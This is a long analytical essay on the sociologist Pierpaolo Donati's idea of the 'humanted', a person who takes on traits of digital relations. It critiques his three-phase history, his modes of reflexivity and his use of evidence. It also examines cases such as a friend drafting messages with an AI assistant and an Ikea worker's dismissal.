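# Pierpaolo Donati on the "humanted" and being human in the digital matrix

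## What Donati means by the "humanted"

"Humanted" is a contraction of "human augmented". The Italian sociologist Pierpaolo Donati coined it for a human being who has grown used to digital relations and taken on some features of the technology behind them. The word comes from "Being human (or what?) in the digital matrix land: the construction of the humanted", the opening chapter of Carrigan and Porpora's *Post-Human Futures* (2021), a collection of essays by social theorists on human enhancement and artificial intelligence. Donati uses it again in *Being Human in a Virtual Society* (2024).

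Donati (born 1946) taught at the University of Bologna for more than four decades and is a former president of the Italian Sociological Association. He is best known for founding "relational sociology", which holds that society consists of the relations between individuals.

In the 2021 chapter, Donati asks when digital enhancement becomes "(really) human". By enhancement he means the use of tools such as information technology, AI and robots to help persons, groups or organisations overcome some limit on what they can do. He finds the question hard because the boundaries of "the human" have always shifted, and because digital devices are more than tools, since they affect who people think they are and how they deal with one another. In his chapter for Carrigan and Porpora, he complains that most writers on enhancement look at the body or mind of one individual. He wants to look at what happens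 between individuals, and the word "humanted" makes little sense without his account of this.

### Relations as realities of their own

Donati thinks that a relationship between two people exists just as they do, whereas the ordinary view treats it as shorthand for how they feel about each other and behave. The relationship emerges from what they do to and with each other, has properties that neither person has alone, and affects both of them in turn. *The dream of transcending the human through the digital matrix* (Donati, 2019) gives the example of people who are each good, and who are close, but who together create a quarrelsome and unpleasant relationship.

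Two sisters may both be generous and honest, yet argue every time they meet. Friends of either one would find nothing wrong with her. The sisters argue because of a pattern they have built up together, in which one offers advice, the other hears criticism, and both arrive remembering the last visit. Donati thinks people with good intentions can get bad results like this because neither has seen or looked after the relation itself.

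Donati argues that persons depend very strongly on relations. In a passage from his *Relational Sociology* that the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2012) posted on his blog, Donati compares relations with others to air and food. A person is more than the air and food he or she takes in, but dies without them. Donati adds that a person cut off from all relations with others also loses the relation with himself or herself.

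Other relational sociologists, such as François Dépelteau and Christopher Powell, object that Donati gives relations a solid structure and a moral value, when social life is really a fluid series of transactions. The example of the sisters shows that two people's characters alone will not predict how they get on. It does not settle the dispute, because a critic can reply that their characters and shared history together would, without treating the relation as a third thing. Donati can probably concede part of this, since his argument about technology only requires that relations affect people in ways nobody could infer by studying each individual separately.

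Several of his other terms follow from this picture. A *relational good* is a benefit that exists only in and through a relation; his standard examples are trust, cooperation, care and friendship. In *When Relational Subjects generate relational goods*, a chapter from a book he wrote with the British sociologist Margaret Archer, Donati (2015) distinguishes these goods from material things, ideas and services because they consist of social relations. Nobody can own a friendship alone. A *relational evil* is the harmful counterpart, such as the ongoing quarrel between the sisters.

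*Personal reflexivity* is the inner conversation in which people consider themselves and decide what to do. They might ask, "Was I unfair to her? Should I ring?" The sisters exercise *relational reflexivity* when they consider how they are with each other and judge whether that is good or bad in itself. Someone may be very practised at personal reflexivity but hopeless at the relational kind. Donati thinks machines can influence both, in ways that differ from person to person.

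*Morphogenesis*, finally, is Archer's term for the process by which social structure, culture and persons change one another over time. People always start inside arrangements they did not choose. By acting, they either reproduce those arrangements (morphostasis) or alter them, and the altered arrangements then shape whoever acts next. In a second 2021 chapter, *Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations*, Donati applies the scheme to digital technology and argues that a cycle can begin with either structure or culture. It begins with structure when, for example, a school puts a robot into a classroom. The robot alters the network of relations between teacher and pupils, which changes how the pupils act, and the pupils then carry new ideas, such as what counts as help, into the culture around them. It begins with culture when people adopt new software, change how they think and communicate,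 and then reorganise their workplaces and families to suit. In both versions, people are passive towards either structure or culture and active towards the other. Donati insists on the active part because people can respond to a change by thinking about it.

Many such cycles lead to what he calls *hybridisation*, in which digital machines and their ways of operating mix with human elements in social practices. This mixing can turn out well or badly.

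### The digital matrix and Matrix Land

In Donati's account, people mix with the *digital technological matrix*, or DTM, a phrase he uses in two senses. In the cultural sense, it means a worldwide symbolic code, a set of symbols with rules for using them to interpret the world. Designers working from this code create devices that help or replace human action, either by mediating between people or by making it unnecessary for them to deal with one another. In the structural sense, the DTM is all digital technology, including methods and systems as well as machines. Donati connects the two senses with terms from computing, placing the matrix's software in culture and its hardware in the social structure, where it occupies positions as nodes in networks.

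The cultural sense matters most to Donati's argument, and it has a religious background. In an earlier book, he wrote about the "theological matrix" of society, meaning the vision of ultimate values that every civilisation has, whether or not it believes in a god. He argues that the DTM is now taking over that role. In the new matrix, humanity and the cosmos evolve indefinitely with no goal, whereas in older ones a supernatural reality created and sustains the world. As a symptom, he cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of human beings as "Nature's beautiful glitch".

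Donati also intends "matrix" to recall the 1999 science fiction film of that name. In the film, machines draw energy from human bodies and keep most people in a simulated world that they take for reality. Donati retells the scene in which Morpheus tells Neo that the Matrix is all around them and that Neo was born a prisoner in it. He calls this condition *Matrix Land*. He sets aside the film's killer robots but keeps the idea of an environment so pervasive that its inhabitants no longer notice it. In the chapter for Carrigan and Porpora, Matrix Land is a digital environment in which humanity lives ever further from its natural origin. People there lose their hold on historical time and ordinary space, and come to believe that what they once took for real was the illusion. Donati presents this future as possible but uncertain. He says elsewhere that he is describing a trend, since several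 cultural matrices coexist in any society and may conflict.

Donati explains why this code should win out over the others by comparing it to money. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons had treated money, power, influence and commitment to values as the general media through which modern societies coordinate action. Donati thinks the other three became subordinate to money. He calls money the "G.O.D." of modern society, short for "generator of diversity", and thinks the digital code now holds that position. In his view, it processes even symbols of life and death, justice and injustice, and worthy and unworthy. A restaurant's star rating is a small example of what he seems to have in mind, because it reduces a many-sided judgement to a number that can be sorted and ranked.

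The comparison is suggestive but flawed. Money could subordinate other values because it has a common unit, so a price puts a house and a haircut on one scale. Binary encoding provides no such scale, since a hospital scan, a love letter and a credit score can all be stored on the same disk as 0s and 1s without becoming exchangeable. When digital systems do rank people or things on a single scale, someone has chosen that scale, and it is often money.

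A related difficulty is that Donati uses the same name, the DTM, for both a worldview and the equipment. A monastery with a website uses the DTM in the structural sense, but its monks may reject all the ultimate values that Donati ascribes to the DTM in the cultural sense. He can argue that long use of the equipment tends to bring the worldview with it, but that is a causal claim, and the shared name makes it seem true by definition.

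### Three phases, and where the humanted appears

Donati sets out the history of all this in a table with three columns, which in outline runs as follows.

| Phase | Human type | Code | People and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Before the digital matrix | *Homo faber*, "man architect" | Analogue | People design and master machines, which remain passive tools |
| II. Transition to the matrix | *Homo aedificatus*, "(re)constructed man" | Binary | More intelligent and autonomous technologies "redefine" the human being |
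| III. A society that the matrix drives | *Homo digitalis*, "digital man" | Quantum | People get used to digital relations and take on digital features: the humanted |

*Faber* means "maker" and *aedificatus* means "built", so the Latin names mark a change from humans who build to humans who are built. Machines in the first phase may be very sophisticated, and Donati grants that they already affect their users, but they do not think, and nobody confuses dealing with a machine with dealing with a person. He notes in Carrigan and Porpora that Enlightenment writers were already comparing human beings to machines; the French physician La Mettrie published *L'Homme Machine* in 1747. Yet until the twenty-first century, he says, people still treated *relations* between humans as different in kind from mechanical ones. He worries that the digital revolution erases this distinction between relations.

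In the second phase, smart devices replace the analogue parts of society. Identities and relations, which people had taken for granted as human, become hybrid and "mentalized", by which Donati means that people come to locate them in thought and communication and leave out the body. The humanted belongs only to the third phase, where Donati defines it in one line: "Human beings become accustomed to digital relations and take digital features from them". In *Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations*, he explains more fully that people who deal repeatedly with machines can absorb parts of the machines' logic of communication into their way of relating to others. A plausible example would be someone who has come to expect every friend to answer within minutes and drops the slow ones as one would close a frozen program.

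A humanted differs from a cyborg, which has machine parts in its body. The humanted needs no implant and may own only a phone, while a patient with a pacemaker may treat other people just as before. The humanted is also different from a humanlike robot, because it is a human who has acquired machine traits rather than a machine that has acquired human ones. *The basic sociological problem of artificial intelligence* (Carrigan, 2024) reproduces a passage from the 2024 book in which Donati sets aside whether engineers can build a machine that emulates the human mind. He asks instead how new technologies change people by changing what they know and how they communicate.

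The word "humanted" is slightly misleading because "augmented" suggests a gain, while the definition requires only a change. A person whose digital habits made them quicker and better informed but also a worse friend would count as humanted in both respects.

### How the idea developed

Donati reached the term over a series of Routledge volumes called "The future of the human". In the first, from 2019, he introduced Matrix Land and argued that digital enhancement is more human the more it allows for relationships that humanise the person. In the abstract of his contribution, he locates human transcendence primarily in relationships between persons and denies that an enhanced individual or a humanlike machine can supply it. The second, from 2020, dealt with the hybridisation of identities, relations and organisations. He introduced the humanted in the third, which Carrigan and Porpora published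 on 12 April 2021.

The 2024 book brings these ideas together. Its publisher lists "Human augmented (Humanted)" among the keywords, which confirms how Donati built the word, and one section of the second chapter is titled "The transition to the Humanted". Much of the first chapter seems to go back to 2019. Two of its four section headings match headings in *The dream of transcending the human* word for word, and a passage from the book quoted in *A relational theory of existential challenge* (Carrigan, 2024) repeats a paragraph from that article's conclusion. The 2024 date is therefore weak evidence that Donati rethought the idea after chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the general public in late 2022. The introduction is more open in tone than the talk of Matrix Land would suggest. In it, Donati allows that today's technological society may turn out to be "the realization of a more advanced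 humanism". There is no known restatement of the idea from 2025 or 2026.

### The quantum step

The weakest part of the three-phase account is the change of code between the second phase and the third. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit, the unit of quantum computing, can be in a weighted combination of the two, which physicists write as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|².

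Donati means this at least partly literally. In *Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations* he calls the internet a "quantum network" that transmits information with qubits. From this he concludes that virtual relations that follow quantum physics contaminate relations that follow classical physics, and so "dematerialise" human agency.

This is false as a description of today's internet. Fibre-optic cables, copper wires and radio links carry signals that the equipment at each end decodes as ordinary bits. Routers copy and forward packets of data, and senders resend any that are lost. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown qubit, so a network of qubits would have to run on different principles. Physicists have built links and small networks that send qubits, largely for research and for distributing encryption keys, but people's messages and video calls do not travel as qubits. The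 internet's lasers and transistors depend on quantum physics, but that does not set it apart from Donati's first phase, which includes the transistor radio.

Donati may intend the quantum code as a metaphor. His table pairs it with a "relationalist" view of reality, and his bibliography includes Alexander Wendt's 2015 book *Quantum Mind and Social Science*, in which Wendt tries to rebuild social theory on quantum foundations. If people had no definite identity until an interaction produced one, they would be a little like qubits. But a metaphor cannot dematerialise anyone, and Donati does not need it. In the same chapter he describes the digital matrix as working through sequences of 0s and 1s, which already allow every gradation and combination he wants.

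The definition of the humanted does not depend on qubits. It describes people growing used to digital relations and picking up digital features, which could happen just as easily over a binary network. The sharp border between the second and third phases is harder to defend without qubits. If both phases run on the same code, they differ by degree, in how far people have adopted the technology's ways as their own. We would then expect to find people at every point along the scale, including some who are hardly affected, and no particular year in which *Homo digitalis* arrived.

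## How to tell what technology has done to a person's identity and reflexivity

If people become humanted by degrees, anyone who applies the word to a person needs to be able to say how far and in what way that person has changed. Three distinctions that Donati draws in *Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations* can serve as a procedure for this, though he does not present them as one. They concern where the change began, which parts of a person's life it connects, and how the person reflects on the machine. He considers reflection the most important, because he thinks the kind and extent of hybridisation depend on it.

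### Where the change began and what it connects

If a cycle of hybridisation began in structure, Donati places the person's own contribution in culture, and vice versa. An observer who knows where the cycle began can therefore tell where to look for that contribution.

One of Donati's examples of a change that starts with structure is a football team with a robot goalkeeper that stops every shot. He asks what would happen to the players if two teams agreed to field one each, but doesn't answer. Presumably the strikers would give up shooting and everyone would have to find some other point to the game. The change starts when the robot takes a position on the pitch, and the players' ideas about football would have to adjust afterwards. The order is reversed in a family that moves its conversations to a group chat. Its members first get used to short notes and photographs. Their roles in the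 family shift later, when the daughter who reads the chat most becomes its organiser and a grandfather without a phone stops hearing about Sunday lunch.

Donati also considers how well a person's identity fits their position. If a nurse thinks that care means touch, but her job is now to supervise a lifting robot, her identity conflicts with her position. Another nurse in the same job may feel no conflict. Donati thinks hybridisation takes hold when culture and structure reinforce each other and people adapt to both.

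The starting point often depends on how far back one looks. An office worker may start using an AI assistant out of curiosity (culture) after the employer has bought a licence for everybody (structure). The employer bought it because managers had read about AI (culture again).

Donati analyses the change using three parts of life: the person as a natural being with a body and mind, the use of technology, and sociality, meaning life with other people. He draws four paths among them. Medicine is his main example of the path between body and technology, as when a device repairs a damaged organ. People on this path disregard the social context, although he grants that it is always there. There is no hybridisation where body and sociality meet without technology, as when volunteers look after poor and fragile people. The path that joins all three is what "normally" happens in any institution or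 organisation.

Donati gives most attention to the path between technology and sociality, where people disregard their own bodies. His example is someone who says, "I do not use the blog; I am the blog". This blogger began by using the blog as a tool to communicate something. In time, the blogger came to relate to others in the way the blog works, and to value communicating for its own sake.

Donati thinks this alters the inner conversation. He follows Archer in dividing it between an "I" that does the talking, a "Me" made up of what the person has done, and a "You" made up of what the person is willing to do next. Someone wondering whether to post about a quarrel with her brother would normally draw on all three, remembering that she promised him last year to keep family matters private and that she will see him at Christmas. Donati says that time has no duration for the person who *is*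 the blog, so presumably only the current exchange counts.

Donati concludes that an AI has become part of the blogger's mind. This goes too far, since a blog is a publishing tool and need not involve any AI. People also identified with their tools long before computers, as many violinists did with their violins. But the shift from means to norm is easy to recognise in a writer who used to post when she had something to say and now looks for topics to keep to a schedule.

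The paths are hard to separate in practice. A cochlear implant belongs to the path of body and technology while the surgeon is fitting it, and to the path that joins all three when the patient has dinner with her family. Almost everyone with a job is also on that path. The scheme is probably most useful for identifying what people have stopped noticing, such as the family in the surgeon's case and the body in the blogger's.

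### Five modes of reflexivity

Donati's vocabulary for reflection also comes from Archer. Carrigan, in *The Reflexive Imperative and Relational Reflexivity*, describes her interviews with university students, whom she sorted by how they think about their lives. Communicative reflexives think things through by talking with people who are close and similar to them. Autonomous reflexives had learned early to take responsibility for themselves. Meta-reflexives stand back from the way of life they grew up in and look for a better one. Archer was explaining how young people deal with their families and opportunities. Donati turns the idea towards machines and lists five modes:

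- *Dependent*: the person identifies with the digital code and "connects" to the machine without any real relationship, as people do when they identify with their Facebook profile.
- *Autonomous*: the person uses the machine as a simple tool and goes on relating in an analogue way.
- *Critical*, or meta-reflexive: the person keeps redefining what the machine is for, in the light of how earlier uses turned out, so as to reach a more satisfying relationship.
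- *Impeded*: an absorbing routine leads the person to identify with the machine, and this blocks reflection.
- *Fractured*: the person combines digital and analogue ways of relating haphazardly.

Donati calls a message "analogue" when it corresponds in some real way to what is true. He treats the contrast between real and fictitious separately, because a hacker's fake profile can spread false news that has real effects.

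The list omits Archer's communicative mode. The dependent mode may include a form of it in which a machine replaces the friends and relatives who used to help a person finish a thought.

### A worked case

The following case is invented and does not come from Donati. Marta's old friend Ines is going through a divorce, and Marta has started using an AI assistant to help with her messages to Ines.

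The change began in culture, because Marta took up new software. We would therefore expect her first to learn from the assistant what a supportive message sounds like, and then to rearrange the friendship, perhaps by writing more often and calling less. As long as the two still meet, the change follows the path that joins body, technology and sociality. If they stop meeting and only write to each other, the change comes closer to the blogger's path.

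Suppose that one evening Ines receives a kind paragraph that ends with an offer to come round. Marta could have sent the same words in any of the five modes.

In the autonomous mode, she wrote the paragraph and the assistant corrected her spelling. Wang and Luppi (2026) make a similar distinction in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, their study of 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic relationships. They regard AI as an instrument when it fixes spelling or suggests synonyms, and as a third party to the relationship when it interprets the partner and proposes what to say and why.

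Marta at first sent the assistant's drafts unchanged, and noticed that Ines's answers got shorter. A month later, in the critical mode, she asked it what Ines might be feeling, thought its draft sounded like a leaflet, and wrote her own. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, found a similar habit among 26 people, aged 19 to 30, who had asked AI for advice on dealing with others. In close relationships, they generally wanted its ideas but disliked its wording. One man said he had absorbed its lessons and could now handle similar situations alone. Those who found it helpful in their relationships tended to use it less over time.

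In the dependent mode, Marta pasted in Ines's last message and sent whatever came back, and she thinks she is a good friend because the messages are good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes extreme versions of this in conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest and appeared to send its words with little or no change.

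In the impeded mode, Marta opens the assistant whenever Ines's name appears on her screen and never asks herself what she would like to say. In the fractured mode, the assistant wrote tonight's paragraph, but Marta poured out yesterday's herself at two in the morning and didn't edit it. She could not explain either choice, and Ines has begun to wonder who is writing.

Donati would presumably call Marta heavily hybridised in the dependent and impeded modes, and hardly at all in the autonomous one. The critical mode is more interesting because she has taken something from the machine but still directs the friendship herself. Donati makes the outcome depend on the network around a person as well as on the person, so if all of Marta's friends answer within minutes in flawless paragraphs, she will find it harder to send slow, badly written replies.

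### Why identity and relations change together

In his chapter for Carrigan and Porpora, Donati calls identities and social relations "co-constitutive", meaning that each forms through the other. Suppose Marta comes to believe that she is no good with words. She leaves more of her replies to the assistant, Ines finds them smooth and confides in her less, and Marta takes this as proof that she was right. Donati still wants observers to distinguish identities from relations and follow both over time, because he regards them as realities of different orders.

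A case in Wang and Luppi fits Donati's argument well. A wife learned that her husband had used ChatGPT to write every card he had given her and several months of apologies. Wang and Luppi call this a "covert triad", a relationship that looks like two people but works as three, with only one partner aware of it. They say that discovery in such cases makes the whole history of the exchange look inauthentic. The husband's own reflexivity, however good, would not have shown what had happened to the marriage.

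Other findings fit Donati's account less well. Most of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed said AI had changed them for the better, for instance by teaching them to communicate or giving them confidence, but about half reported little or no effect on their relationships. If the interviewees are right, a person can change while their relationships stay much the same. Donati could reply that Wan and Hwang interviewed only the AI users, whose friends and parents might have noticed more change.

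It is also unclear how much of the effect is digital. Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026), in *Human 2.0?*, review an experiment in which people imagined receiving a text from a friend. Those who believed that AI had helped with it saw less effort in the message and felt less satisfied with the relationship than those who believed the friend had written it alone. The results were no different when the helper was another person. People seem to have minded that the friend had handed over the effort, which could happen without any digital matrix. Reactions to imagined messages may differ from reactions to real ones, though. In experiments with real conversations, AI-suggested replies made people write faster and sometimes seem more cooperative.

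### Donati's evidence and Susan Greenfield

Donati says that qualitative and quantitative research provides "some empirical evidence" of hybridisation, and lists five points. He names a source for only one of them, a 2009 book by the British neuroscientist Susan Greenfield. He reports that she suggests the decline of reading in favour of computer games and short messages threatens our neurological makeup and our social structures. Elsewhere he cites her 2014 book, *Mind Change*, for the claim that technology seriously influences the brain and mind.

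Donati's other points are general observations: people alter their pace, rhythm and sense of self; digital relations remove the randomness that makes life interesting; and we "expect more from technology and less from each other", a phrase from the subtitle of Sherry Turkle's 2011 book *Alone Together*. Many readers will recognise themselves in these observations, which are a reasonable source of hypotheses. But Donati gives no samples, comparisons or dates, so we cannot tell from his remarks how many people have changed, in which mode, or whether the technology was responsible.

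Greenfield's claims have drawn strong criticism. In a 2015 *BMJ* editorial, *The debate over digital technology and young people*, Bell, Bishop and Przybylski accused her of confusing correlation with causation, relying on anecdote and weak studies, and taking her case to the media while ignoring calls to publish it in peer-reviewed journals. They found no scientific basis for her speculation that online interaction might trigger autism or "autistic-like traits". On friendship and identity, the subjects closest to Donati's, they said that most research contradicted her, finding that social networking tended to strengthen teenagers' existing friendships and that people mostly portrayed themselves accurately on Facebook.

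Greenfield (2015), in *The Impact of Screen Technologies*, replied that her critics had never defined the "typical" internet use they considered harmless. She said that *Mind Change* was a book for general readers and drew on studies that had already passed peer review. She conceded that many of the findings leave it unclear which is the cause and which is the effect. Her main argument was that experience is known to change the brain, so it would be surprising if many hours a day at a screen did not. That is fair, but learning the piano changes the brain too, so a change in the brain is not enough to show that someone has a weaker sense of who they are.

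Two later studies used scans from the same large American project on adolescent brains. Nivins, Sauce and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term impact of digital media on brain development in children*, followed children from about age ten for up to four years. They found that digital media did not alter the development of the cortex's surface area or of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Heavy social media use was associated with a slightly smaller cerebellum, but the difference was below the threshold they had set for a meaningful effect.

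Atalay, Newman and Druzgal (2026) give Greenfield more support in *Screen Time Is Associated with Altered Neural Maturation*. They too found no link between screen time and grey matter density, but with a more sensitive method they found differences in the tissue's fine structure in eight of the thirteen regions they examined. They relied on parents' reports of screen time, did not adjust for sleep or mental health, and say that controlled experiments would be needed to establish a cause.

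Even if Greenfield were clearly proved right, this would do little to support Donati's diagnosis, because none of these scans can show whether someone is using a machine critically or by unthinking routine. He might have done better to cite critics of hers such as Bell and colleagues, who report that people who use social networks to avoid social difficulties tend to feel worse, whereas those who use them to deal with social challenges do better. This finding is quite close to his own view that a technology's effects depend on how a person uses it.

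### Overlapping modes and the missing threshold

The dependent and impeded modes are hard to tell apart because Donati defines both by the person's identification with the machine. Perhaps the dependent person still reflects, but in terms set by the machine, while habit keeps the impeded person from reflecting at all. This distinction is sensible, but it concerns an inner conversation that nobody else can hear, and an observer would see both Martas paste in a message and send the reply.

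Asking Marta may not help, because a person whose reflexivity is impeded will have trouble reporting it. People's judgements in the moment are also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to distorted beliefs, or to judgements and actions inconsistent with their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. When users appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote, they gave a thumbs-up less often than average, and some later said "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had written and they had sent.

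A person may also show different modes in different relationships. Marta may be autonomous with her manager, dependent with a former boyfriend and critical with Ines, all in one afternoon. Anyone making a diagnosis would then have to specify which relationship it was about. Donati should welcome this, since his sociology centers on relationships.

Donati offers no way to measure these changes, and no threshold at which someone becomes humanted. In a related study, Anthropic had a model rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations on a scale from "none" to "severe". The potential for users to act against their own values was severe in roughly 1 conversation in 6,000, and mild in about 1 in 50. A graded scale suits a condition that comes in degrees. But Donati would want to know about the friendship with Ines, and these ratings cover single conversations, in which she never appears, and take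 the user's own values as the standard.

*PAUSE* (2026), a questionnaire for reflecting on one's own use of AI, is closer to Marta's situation. One item covers using AI to draft personal messages, and another covers having had a meaningful conversation of more than 20 minutes without AI in the past week. The drafting item could not distinguish a critical Marta, who reads the draft and then writes her own message, from a dependent Marta, who sends the draft. The conversation item at least concerns what happens between people. A fuller test would also have to include questions for Ines, and a follow-up with both friends after some months to see whether Marta can still write to Ines without help.

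## How to judge whether an enhancement is human

Even a complete diagnosis of Marta and Ines would not settle whether the assistant had done them any good. In his chapter for Carrigan and Porpora, Donati writes that improving the performance of a person or group with a digital device is "completely insufficient" to show that the consequences are properly human. The device must also have good effects on people's lives with one another. By his criterion, an enhancement is more human the more it allows relationships in which people develop as persons.

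An assessment of the body or mind alone can miss such effects. Researchers testing a memory aid might give people the same task with and without it, and count the aid a success if scores rise and nobody is harmed. Donati would also ask how the aid affects people's relationships. New software might, for instance, halve the time nurses spend on their notes. If they use the saved time to sit with patients, he would presumably call the enhancement more human. If the hospital instead cuts a post and the remaining nurses no longer know their patients' names, he would not, even though each nurse now handles more patients.

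Donati argues that efficiency concerns how people deal with things, whereas the search for relational goods concerns how they deal with one another. He complains that the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker overlooks this when she discusses devices that make someone "more than normal", and that she ignores what those devices would do to the social order.

### Observation, diagnosis and guidance

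To apply the criterion in organisations, Donati proposes a sequence called ODG, for relational observation, diagnosis and guidance. He refers readers to his 1991 book for the details, so the sequence is much older than the technology he applies it to here.

In observation, the people responsible define the AI's task as a problem within a particular set of relations. A school with restless pupils might ask how the teacher and the class stopped listening to each other before buying software to raise each child's marks. Donati favours working at the level between the individual and society as a whole, such as a class or an office, because relational goods can arise there. In diagnosis, the same people decide what would count as a satisfactory effect on those relations and check whether the AI is helping to produce relational goods or relational evils. In guidance, they change the AI and how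 it works so that people can master the situation and produce relational goods themselves. Donati wants all the parties to take part, as in an orchestra, and designers to build a norm of cooperation into the AI.

Donati's example is a self-driving car. For observation, the car's AI must detect the people and objects around it and calculate how their relations to the car could change over the short and medium term. For diagnosis, it must recognise when a collision is possible. For guidance, it must regulate these relations to make driving safer and enable the person in the driver's seat to intervene.

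This example is an odd choice because the relations in it are mostly distances and speeds, and a car engineer would accept all three steps without knowing any relational sociology. Donati's own criterion suggests asking how the technology affects people's relationships. For example, a teenager who no longer needs lifts from her father may lose the only half hour of the day in which they talk, while an old man who has given up driving may be able to visit his friends again.

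Donati extends the procedure to companies, saying their AI should regulate the whole network of producers, distributors and consumers. He admits, "I do not know practical examples already in place". The closest idea he mentions is "distributed responsibility", in which everyone who makes, sells or uses a product shares responsibility for it.

### The Ikea case

Donati gives an example of software doing harm. By his account, an algorithm at Ikea dismissed Marica, a worker at a store near Milan, on 21 November 2017. She was 39, separated from her husband, and had two young children, one of them disabled. The algorithm had scheduled her to start at 7 a.m., but she came at 9, as on her old shift, because she had to look after the children and take the disabled child to therapy. She had explained this to her manager, who said he would consider it, but "the algorithm worked on its own and fired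 her". Donati adds that Ikea later dismissed other workers for not complying with the algorithm.

News and court reports support Donati's account of Marica Ricutti's family and the disputed hours, but not his account of who dismissed her. Software set the shifts, but the company dismissed her for disciplinary reasons. Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, licenziati una madre con figlio disabile e padre per 5 minuti*, an Italian news report that quotes the newspaper *La Stampa*, describes an algorithm that drew up the rota for Ikea's 6,500 Italian employees every six months from customer numbers, staff numbers and each department's needs. In the BBC's *Ikea in Italy row over sacked Milan single mum*, Ikea defends the dismissal on the grounds that Ricutti had chosen her own hours without warning her managers, while she says they had assured her they were taking her situation into account.

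A Milan labour judge sided with Ikea. In the first ruling, quoted in Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, giudice respinge ricorso mamma licenziata*, the judge found that Ikea had met 15 of the 17 needs Ricutti had called indispensable. She had set her own hours on two days, the first without any specific family need, and had once closed her restaurant till at the busiest time to take a break. The same judge confirmed the dismissal in November 2018 (ANSA, 2018). According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Marica Ricutti, mamma con figlio disabile, licenziata. Giudice dà ragione a Ikea*, the judge also relied in the second ruling on the fact that she had sworn loudly at a superior. But the judge did not make her pay Ikea's costs, partly because she had kept to her old shifts on a union official's advice and had sworn during a very difficult time at home and at work. The union called the dismissal disproportionate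 and said it would appeal.

Donati's remark about other workers is also doubtful. Blitz Quotidiano reported one other dismissal that week, that of a father in Bari who, according to his union, had overstayed a break by five minutes.

Donati warns that managers will dismiss people and blame the algorithm, whose supposed personality he calls "a convenient managerial fiction". But the Ikea managers defended the decision as their own, and Donati himself blames the algorithm when he retells the case. The software may still have contributed. Marco Beretta, a union representative, said innovations such as algorithms had made it harder to accommodate workers' circumstances, and the factors *La Stampa* listed do not include a child's therapy.

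Someone applying Donati's procedure to the case would look beyond how to staff a restaurant at 7 a.m. They would observe the children's school and therapy, the colleagues Ricutti swapped shifts with, the managers, and the customers waiting at the closed till. In their diagnosis, they would find that Ricutti and her managers no longer trusted each other, but also that her co-workers cared enough to walk out for two hours in support of her. Their guidance might be to mark therapy appointments as fixed in the software, let staff arrange more swaps themselves, and make one manager answerable for every exception.

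Donati thinks managers will always have to supervise this kind of software because it cannot handle every individual case. However, according to the judge, Ikea's managers did make exceptions for Ricutti and even asked other coordinators to be flexible for her sake, but the relationship still broke down. Donati doesn't explain how much those coordinators, who may have had children too, should have given up for her.

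### Scorecards in British banks

Donati has better evidence from banking. For *Ethics of care and co-worker relationships in UK banks*, Laaser and Bolton (2017) conducted 82 hours of interviews with 39 people from five large British banks between 2011 and 2014. Each had worked in banking for at least ten years, and five were managers. The banks' computers recorded when staff logged on, how long they spent with each customer and what they sold, and fed this into a personal scorecard. Managers then ranked staff on a fixed curve, so some people were rated as underperformers even if everyone met their targets.

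Staff who had joined before this system remembered their branches as "like a family". They said colleagues now saw each other as rivals, and one mortgage adviser said that anything not on the scorecard had become irrelevant. Some long-serving staff still looked after others. One woman protested to her manager when two colleagues who had hit their targets were labelled underperformers. Another wrote a guide for struggling teams and said that the teams who used it sold 50% more.

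This supports Donati's view that a company can measure and reward individual performance in ever more detail while its employees stop caring for one another. It is weaker evidence that digital technology caused this. Interviewees volunteered or were referred by other interviewees, and many were comparing the present with their memories of the 1980s. The monitoring did not involve AI or robots, and managers can rank staff on a fixed curve without digital technology. The monitoring also followed deregulation, redundancies and a new emphasis on sales.

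The interviews also count against Donati's proposal to build a norm of cooperation into the AI, because the banks had already tried something similar. Their scorecards included behavioural targets, such as supporting others and helping them achieve their goals. Staff told Laaser and Bolton that these targets hardly mattered compared with sales, and that managers used them mainly to mark down people whose sales were poor or whom they wanted to rank lower anyway.

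### Three scenarios and the lists of principles

Donati describes three ways a whole society might handle such technology. In *adaptive* morphogenesis, people take up whatever is useful, without a goal set beforehand, and limit the harm by trial and error. A bank, for example, might wait until its staff fell ill and then reduce the number of targets. In *turbulent* morphogenesis, people welcome every mixture of human and machine as progress and have no prior moral norms for refusing any of them. They find it normal to treat robots as human and to robotise the human body.

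Donati prefers *relationally steered* morphogenesis, in which people distinguish mixtures that humanise from those that do not. Makers and users design technology together so that it enriches human relationships instead of absorbing or replacing them. He considers this possible but much harder than reducing harm, and he refers readers to the journal *Relational Social Work* for practical examples. The adaptive and steered scenarios may be more alike than he suggests. People often agree that something is harmful long before they agree on what a good relationship is, and a society that kept removing harms to friendship and family life might come close to the one Donati wants.

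He doubts that the current lists of AI principles will lead there. He quotes several, including the seven requirements of the European Union's high-level expert group on AI, which include human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. He calls such principles important but fears that they are "wishful thinking", partly because they are hard to implement without a clear account of what a human person is. He also thinks they don't adequately address how persons develop through relations. A privacy rule might protect what Marta types into her assistant about Ines's divorce, but it would not affect whether Marta still calls Ines.

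The first objection is now somewhat weaker. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made human oversight, transparency and robustness legal requirements for high-risk systems, without legislators first having to agree on human nature. The other objection is stronger, but Donati quotes a set of robotics principles, from a 2016 study for the European Parliament, that includes preventing technology from being used to promote "the loss of social ties".

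### Chatbots and time with other people

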